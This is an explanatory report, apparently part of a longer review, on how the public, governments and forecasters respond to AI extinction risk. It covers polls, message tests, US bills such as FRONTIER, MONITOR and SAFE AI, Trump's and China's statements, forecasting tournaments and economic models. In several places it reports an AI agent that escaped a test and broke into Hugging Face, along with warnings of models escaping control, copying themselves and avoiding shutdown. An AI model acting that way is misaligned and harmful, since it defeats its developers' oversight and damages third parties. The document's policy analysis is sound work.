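Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Most of the evidence for these tendencies comes from research on other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the readiness of most Americans to tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival, though people could admit a danger and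 then avoid thinking about it. In March, 51% told Quinnipiac that AI was moving faster than they had expected, which fits the second explanation fairly well, since people who underestimate exponential growth would be surprised by its speed.

For the third, Trippenbach and colleagues point to internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the two open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news reports described the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. The timing fits the idea that a single recognisable victim moves people more than a warning of danger to everyone, though search data can't show what people were thinking.

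Politics could explain why people rank AI so low, without assuming anything special about their psychology. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. A voter who fears AI but sees no difference between the parties gains little by basing their vote on it. The Future of Life Institute's poll also found that many Americans regard advanced AI as inevitable, which would discourage such voters further. Neither poll tested this explanation.

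Protest turnout would be a better sign of commitment than a survey answer, because marching takes much more time than answering a pollster. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings had not produced mass mobilisation. But low turnout would be consistent with every explanation above, from disbelief to resignation.

### Which warnings move people?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Because people can't rate everything highly this way, the method separates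 messages that would all do well on an ordinary rating scale.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last with most groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did somewhat better, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that people worry more about human misuse than about autonomous agents.

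The method shows only which messages people prefer to others. One of the six themes has to come last even if all of them would persuade people to act. Choosing a message as compelling is also much easier than signing a petition or calling a legislator. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme, and clumsy wording could have done the same to the existential risk theme. The focus groups complicated the result for jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

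Trippenbach and colleagues address a counterexample in a footnote. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced opinion and policy even though it was about mass death. They respond that in 1983 many people remembered the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. By the same reasoning, the break-in at Hugging Face may have given people a real event to connect with the fear of rogue AI. Their test took place nine months before the break-in, so a new one might produce a different ranking.

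Even if warning about job losses is the best way to recruit people, those recruits may have different goals from campaigners worried about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that worry about everyday harms can create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce the larger risks. Independent testing, for example, would do both. But a truck driver who joins a campaign to save his job may be satisfied with a law requiring human drivers, which would do nothing about a misaligned superintelligence.

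Some evidence suggests that the extinction argument can persuade people who hear all of it. At a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares summarised his book in about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, before taking questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event, asking how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

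Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one, and 54 didn't change theirs. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but people could only choose from seven ranges, so the median can jump 20 points when a few people in the middle move up.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Before the event, familiarity with the subject made no significant difference to people's estimates, but afterwards those who knew less gave higher ones. The newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may not yet have heard the best replies.

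The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the comparison includes only about half of the roughly 180 people there. They answered the same questions about an hour apart with the speaker, Soares, in the room, so some may have given the answer they thought he wanted, though the survey was anonymous. Soares was also an author of the study. There was no control group and no later survey to see whether the change lasted. Field's experiment, which assigned short texts at random, avoided several of these problems and found no clear effect, but its participants read for only a few minutes, while Soares's audience heard an hour of argument.

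Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same sentence in 2024, as had 70% of 1,001 American voters in July 2023. Those voters could agree without giving anything up or putting AI ahead of other issues. When *The Argument* had voters choose just two issues three years later, 6% chose AI.

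## How have governments and politicians responded?

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and they were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They didn't mention extinction, although the heads of three leading AI companies had warned of it five months earlier.

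At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which dangers they would test for and what they would do if a model proved too risky. When governments met in Paris in February 2025, their joint statement focused instead on making AI inclusive and sustainable, and it didn't repeat the warning of catastrophe. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the meeting he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Britain complained, among other things, that it did too little about national security.

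India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, with "safe and trusted AI" as one of seven themes. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS describes a move away from safety towards "sovereignty, investment, and adoption", while newer models were drawing attention back to the risks. It also sees a consensus forming that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. The promise to do so, made in Seoul, has therefore lasted better than the attention to catastrophe at the summits.

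None of this is good evidence that the danger had shrunk. Each host chose the subject of its meeting, and the United States had elected a president who wanted less regulation. The report by Bengio and colleagues, which grew out of the Bletchley meeting, still discussed loss of control in the month governments met in New Delhi.

### Trump and the race with China

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was concerned about losing to China, and thought the United States was about a year ahead.

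Four days later, after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026). He grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). On 21 September he promised that the Justice Department would "rein things in if we have to", but said that he himself would only encourage AI (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings*, 2026). The next day he told the United Nations that American documents would from now on call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). The term could then refer to ordinary chatbots as well as the machines Sanders wants to ban.

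By November Trump was a little milder. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti, in *Трамп заявил, что риски ИИ преувеличены и их можно контролировать* (2026), reported that he called the risks of AI exaggerated and controllable, which implies that some exist.

Trump's main reason, that whoever wins AI wins, hardly changed. That is a serious argument if AI's builders keep control of it, because a rival with much better AI might break codes or design weapons that nobody else could match. But Coxon and Hubinger fear a system that nobody controls, and a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California would be no safer for Americans than one that escaped in Beijing. Even on Trump's own estimate, a country with a year's lead could spend several months on safety and still be ahead. To rule that out, he would have to argue that the lead is small or fragile, but he had just told reporters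 that a year is "considered a lot".

His administration has been stricter than his posts suggest. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. The White House then set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, and an executive order of 2 June disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties asked what legal authority and technical tests the decision was based on (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

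The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps and others amount to de facto licensing. Five Democratic senators complained in August that the oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). By early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

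The US government dismisses the risk of extinction but treats the most capable models as a danger to national security. These positions are consistent, because a model that can hack a power company is a security problem whether or not any machine will ever want to take over. Trump's word "hoax" is therefore a poor guide to what his officials will allow.

### Four proposals in Congress

Members of Congress were writing AI bills well before the September alarm. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill that would require developers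 to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut off such systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill that week, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

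The four proposals in the table received most of their present form between September and December.

| Proposal | Risk it assumes | What it would require | Where it stood on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | AI that people can't control and that could disempower humanity | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has rules in place | Introduced in September, with long odds |
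| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | A single disaster involving weapons, crimes by an AI system or loss of control | Published safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports, with emergency power to stop a model | Bipartisan bill in July; revised in November without its Republican co-leader |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Loss of control and other serious threats to public safety | Federal approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced on 3 December |
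| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security, including from AI that speeds up AI research | Government evaluators inside companies, federal safety standards, liability, and limits on capability growth if the regulator wants them | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

None of them is law. Those already introduced will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

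On 3 September, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Coxon resigned five days later, so the panic that week can't have prompted the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". Under the bill, the United States would also seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

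The weak point of Sanders and Casar's bill is its definition of superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That is much closer to AGI than to a machine far beyond the best humans. A November article in *Reason*, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), argues that existing systems would be illegal. That is debatable, since current models beat experts at some things and fail at others, but a 20-year prison sentence shouldn't depend on a debatable reading of the definition. Casar seems to have found a narrower target, since in November he called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

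The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarized in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), has far more exact definitions. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must have helped someone make or release a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime or a cyberattack, or evaded its developer's or user's control. This threshold is far below the catastrophes in the extinction argument, since Hurricane Katrina did more than 150 times that much damage.

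Under the July text, the largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. The restriction could apply to a model the company was still developing or using only internally, which matters because the agent that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing.

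However, the verifiers would have to judge whether a company had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. They could at least run tests for hacking, but two competent verifiers could look at the same results on loss of control and give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this problem with using such probabilities in policy.

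Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before release. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had been hearing about the "existential threat to humankind" for years and described developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". The case for licensing doesn't depend on an existential threat. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the act would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does.

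Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three frontier bills. It is the first to deal directly with the pace of development. Under the bill, CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, and could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Rep. Sara Jacobs argued for the bill on more ordinary grounds, complaining in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies.

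Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the delayed parts, including the limits on automated research, would start in September 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so on that forecast the limits would start after such a system already existed.

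These bills also reflect a shift away from overriding state AI laws. California and New York already have laws on frontier AI. A federal draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state rules so broadly that Bullock judged it harmful as written. He thought it was otherwise the best federal framework yet proposed. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. As late as mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and also to override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By December, none of the three frontier bills would override stronger state laws.

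### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was more prominent than in any previous one. But candidates mostly talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children using chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

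*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter *Transformer*, concludes that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, while groups that favour safety rules did well, but these results could be due to a good year for Democrats as much as to the groups' messages. Strong AI legislation is now much more likely than before, according to the analysis, but Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto.

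The elections therefore increased support for regulation but did not give representatives a mandate to act on the extinction argument. A representative who won by promising to keep chatbots away from children may well vote for the SAFE AI Act, but has no obvious reason to fight for its limits on automated research.

### May rivals agree to slow down?

To make his coordinated slowdown possible, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

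On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders was an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the familiar example, but companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can similarly hurt customers, who would pay the same for a worse chatbot. It is hard for the subscribers to prove that anyone made such an agreement. Musk's comment that "Dario is right" falls short of one. Courts don't usually infer an agreement just because rivals behave alike, and each company may decide by itself to slow down.

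A real agreement would carry more legal risk, however good its purpose. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a case in which a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that competition on price would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry couldn't exempt itself by claiming that competition was dangerous. Amodei and Altman can both be right about the law, since companies can probably share a method for testing models without much legal risk, while an agreement on when to release them is the kind that needs a waiver.

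The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its questions opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with testing methods, but it would help less with an agreement on the pace of AI development, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

If Congress set the pace of AI development itself, companies would be obeying a federal limit rather than making a deal with their rivals, and customers could hold elected officials responsible for the result. This may be the best practical argument for the pacing power in the SAFE AI Act, and it is also an answer to critics who think Amodei's plan would create a cartel. However, a federal limit wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

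### What China's warnings mean

Trump said on 14 September that Xi Jinping had just announced China would do nothing to hinder AI. The day before, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an article calling AI a danger to national security. Geo News reports that he singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their hacking abilities. Chen was worried about foreign powers using AI against China, which gives China a reason both to control AI at home and to race to develop it.

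*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), a November essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, is much closer to the views of Bostrom and Good. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

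The idea wasn't new in China, where a national standards committee had published a safety framework in 2024 that mentioned AI systems copying themselves, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. *Qiushi* matters because party officials read it to learn what the leadership considers acceptable to say. Sheehan was commenting on how unusual the wording is, not predicting that China will slow down. The essay is also useful diplomatically, because China wants a larger role in global AI governance and can cite a common danger as a reason for international rules.

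China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026). "Whole life cycle" could cover training and internal testing as well as release, but it could equally mean closer control of what chatbots tell Chinese users, which has been a large part of China's AI regulation so far. There is no text yet, so it is unclear which risks the law will address.

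Trump's argument for speed is strongest if China is certain not to hold back. In the American debate, the essay and the announcement mainly weaken that premise. Two months of Chinese statements don't prove that China would hold back, but they make it harder to claim that asking it to would be pointless.

### Europe's law and Britain's institute

The European Union already has a comprehensive law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A code of practice that companies can use to show compliance lists four risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological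 and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the AI Act's rules for AI in areas such as hiring and policing by up to 16 months. It left the rules for powerful models in place. The Commission said that technical standards weren't ready and that businesses needed simpler rules, though people who think fear of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms could cite the proposal as an example.

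The European Commission called for global rules in September 2026, before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). It may have done so because a European law can't do much about a model that a company trains and uses only in the United States.

Britain hosted the Bletchley meeting, but it has relied more on testing than on legislation. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute still studies loss of control, and its results are useful, but it depends on companies' cooperation and can't forbid a release. As alarm spread in September 2026, King Charles III was planning to host representatives of leading AI firms in Scotland, a sign of high-level concern.

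### Which measures need the extinction argument?

A legislator who was certain that AI could never cause human extinction could still support most of these measures. Some sceptics already favour incident reports, outside audits and holding developers responsible for harm. A pathogen that killed a million people would be reason enough to test models for their ability to help make weapons. The Hugging Face break-in alone is a decent argument for ensuring that developers can shut their systems down and that officials can act before a release.

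The case for licensing is less clear-cut. Licensing is expensive and slow, and it may protect large companies from small ones, so its supporters need to point to a danger that penalties after the fact can't deal with. An engineered pandemic is one such danger, because a fine wouldn't undo it. The risk of extinction strengthens the case for licensing, but supporters can make the case without it.

Limits on the growth of capabilities, or on automated research, depend more on the premise that AI could improve faster than people can learn to control it. Someone can accept that premise and still expect a disaster that humanity survives, such as Amodei's example of a botnet that takes over the internet. If METR's evidence of faster research proved wrong, or if progress levelled off, much of the reason for these limits would disappear, but the reason for incident reports would remain.

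The proposed permanent ban on superintelligence depends more on the extinction argument than the other proposals do. If misuse were the only problem, a government could restrict who was allowed to use such a machine, as it does with nuclear material. Forbidding everyone to build one makes most sense if nobody could control it. Sanders also supports a ban because he objects to "AI oligarchs" having that much power (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), but that objection supports breaking up the companies or putting them under public control at least as well as it supports a ban. A ban would also give up whatever good a superintelligence might do, so the case for it requires the risk to be fairly large, unlike the case for incident reports.

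Present harms such as bias would justify fewer of the American measures than any other concern. The catastrophic-risk provisions of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would not prevent another arrest like that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police detained after a false facial recognition match. Preventing one would require rules on how police use AI. Europe has such rules, but the frontier bills leave them to other laws.

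## What do forecasters, economists and religious leaders make of the risk?

A permanent ban on superintelligence would do more good than harm only if the risk is fairly large, and surveys of AI researchers are not a reliable way to estimate that risk. One group of forecasters tried to estimate it better by paying people for accuracy and having those who disagreed argue with each other.

### The extinction tournament

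From June to October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were specialists in those subjects, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events a few months or years away. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning.

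The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. A correct prediction of extinction in 2100 could never be rewarded, so on distant questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. The full report on the tournament also has separate figures for AI.

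| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive. The specialists in the last two rows are those who work on AI. They thought extinction caused by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

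The organisers had hoped that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that after months of discussion, with money at stake, the two groups still disagreed nearly as much as before.

Each group has an obvious weakness. People who already fear AI are more likely to become specialists in its dangers. The superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting elections, wars and prices, where they could start from past cases, but there are no past cases of human extinction.

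### Why didn't the argument help?

Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, tested whether the two sides disagreed because they had never properly understood each other. The study took place in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried half, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much after weeks of reading and discussing the arguments.

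They then looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Since then, an agent has escaped from a test and broken into another company, but nobody has shown a system that can do all three.

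The two groups agreed far more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would lead to extinction, a severe fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Most of the sceptics thought that the world changes slowly, that killing everyone is very hard, and that anyone predicting it within a lifetime needs strong evidence. The worried participants thought that once machines are smarter than people, the burden of proof falls on anyone predicting safety.

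### How the forecasts have turned out

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The superforecasters and the specialists had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening so soon, and the specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three about tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

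Across all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The specialists were less accurate on some green technologies. For example, they expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute found no meaningful correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views of the long-term risks, so the results give little reason to favour the specialists' view on extinction.

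The errors about AI still matter for the 0.38% estimate. In the tournament, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060. If it arrives in 2030 instead, it could go wrong at any point in the last 70 years of the century rather than the last 40, and people will have less time to prepare. A superforecaster who accepted the earlier date and changed nothing else should probably give a somewhat higher estimate, though still far below 20%.

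Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Someone who expected what a leader promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 would have done well. This is a reason to take Amodei and Altman more seriously about what AI will be able to do, but not about what will happen afterwards.

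The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's survey on major risks, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts saw a 2% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2050 and a 0.3% chance of one by 2030. The institute contrasts these figures with Amodei's 25%, which it calls a chance of extinction, although his own wording in 2025, that things might go "really, really badly", was much vaguer.

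Some forecasters abruptly shortened their timelines that autumn. Sentinel, a group that watches for early signs of global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The AI Futures Project had shortened its own timeline earlier that month, after METR's study of Anthropic.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are revising their views too quickly. He had endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. Building a machine that beats experts at everything may also require data from other fields, which a faster lab can't simply generate, and METR's report contains no evidence on that. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic had more computing power for experiments, which would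 explain part of the acceleration without any help from AI.

He is right that these are separate steps. When superhuman AI will arrive is also a separate question from how likely it is to cause extinction, so Sentinel's revision should change someone's estimate of the danger only as far as that estimate depended on having more time.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Economists were slower to join the debate. On 25 September 2026, *AI Risks*, from the Clark Center Forum at the University of Chicago's business school, said that AI risk seemed to have "gone mainstream" over the previous couple of weeks. But Charles Jones of Stanford had already weighed the risk of extinction against income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024).

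Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Society can use AI for T years and then stop, keeping what it has gained and facing no further risk. Jones needs to know how much people value being alive compared with being richer. From what Americans will pay for safety, he takes a year of life to be worth about six times a year's consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the quantity to maximise is the chance of survival times the well-being of the survivors:

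e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The best T is 40 years. People who survive are then about 55 times richer, but there is a 33% chance (1 − e^(−0.4)) that nobody survives.

That alarming conclusion depends almost entirely on how much extra money benefits rich people. Jones also tries a version where the benefit fades faster, so that well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption compared with today's. Today's well-being is still 6, but no amount of money can raise it above 7. In this version, society should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven, since a 6/7 chance of 7 is worth the same as a certain 6.

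If AI also cures diseases, the acceptable risk rises sharply, because people would be risking years of life for the chance to live longer. Someone with a fatal illness might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse.

The model assumes people will have a working off switch, which Yudkowsky and Soares say they won't. It also treats the 1% figure as known. It is mainly useful for showing that two people can agree on the danger and the growth but disagree about whether to go ahead, because they value being very rich differently.

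### What reducing the risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. By that measure, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per head. If that risk is spread over two decades, spending about 5% of GDP a year to remove it would be reasonable.

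He compares this with COVID-19. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk was justified, even when he gave no weight to future generations. His result therefore does not depend on Bostrom's disputed argument about 10¹⁶ future lives. One per cent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, nearly a thousand times the $336 million that AlgorithmWatch attributes to Open Philanthropy for AI safety research.

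But if another billion dollars of research wouldn't make AI any safer, the right amount to spend is nothing, however large the risk. Jones has to assume how effective spending would be, and there is less evidence for that than for the value of a life. He also uses the kind of extinction probability that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy. Still, his result allows for large errors in that probability. Someone who thinks the risk is a tenth of what Jones assumes should still be willing to pay about half a per cent of GDP to remove it.

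### What interest rates can tell us

Unlike people who answer surveys, bond traders have money at stake every day. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that bond prices contain a forecast about AI. Their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, grew out of a January 2023 essay.

If people expect to be far richer in 20 years, they have little reason to save now and would rather borrow. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save at all. Either way, lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. In the standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

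r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year would raise it to 31%. Ordinary growth with a 10% yearly chance of extinction would give 13%.

When the essay appeared, 30-year inflation-protected US bonds paid less than 2%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets expected neither explosive growth nor extinction within 30 years. They also found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, and pointed to older studies in which people who feared nuclear war saved less.

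Markets could be wrong. Traders who know better normally make money by correcting a price, but it is hard to profit from the end of the world. Someone certain that everyone will die in 2035 can borrow and spend, but only as much as a bank will lend. They can also bet against bonds, but they profit only if other traders come to agree with them early enough for them to spend the winnings.

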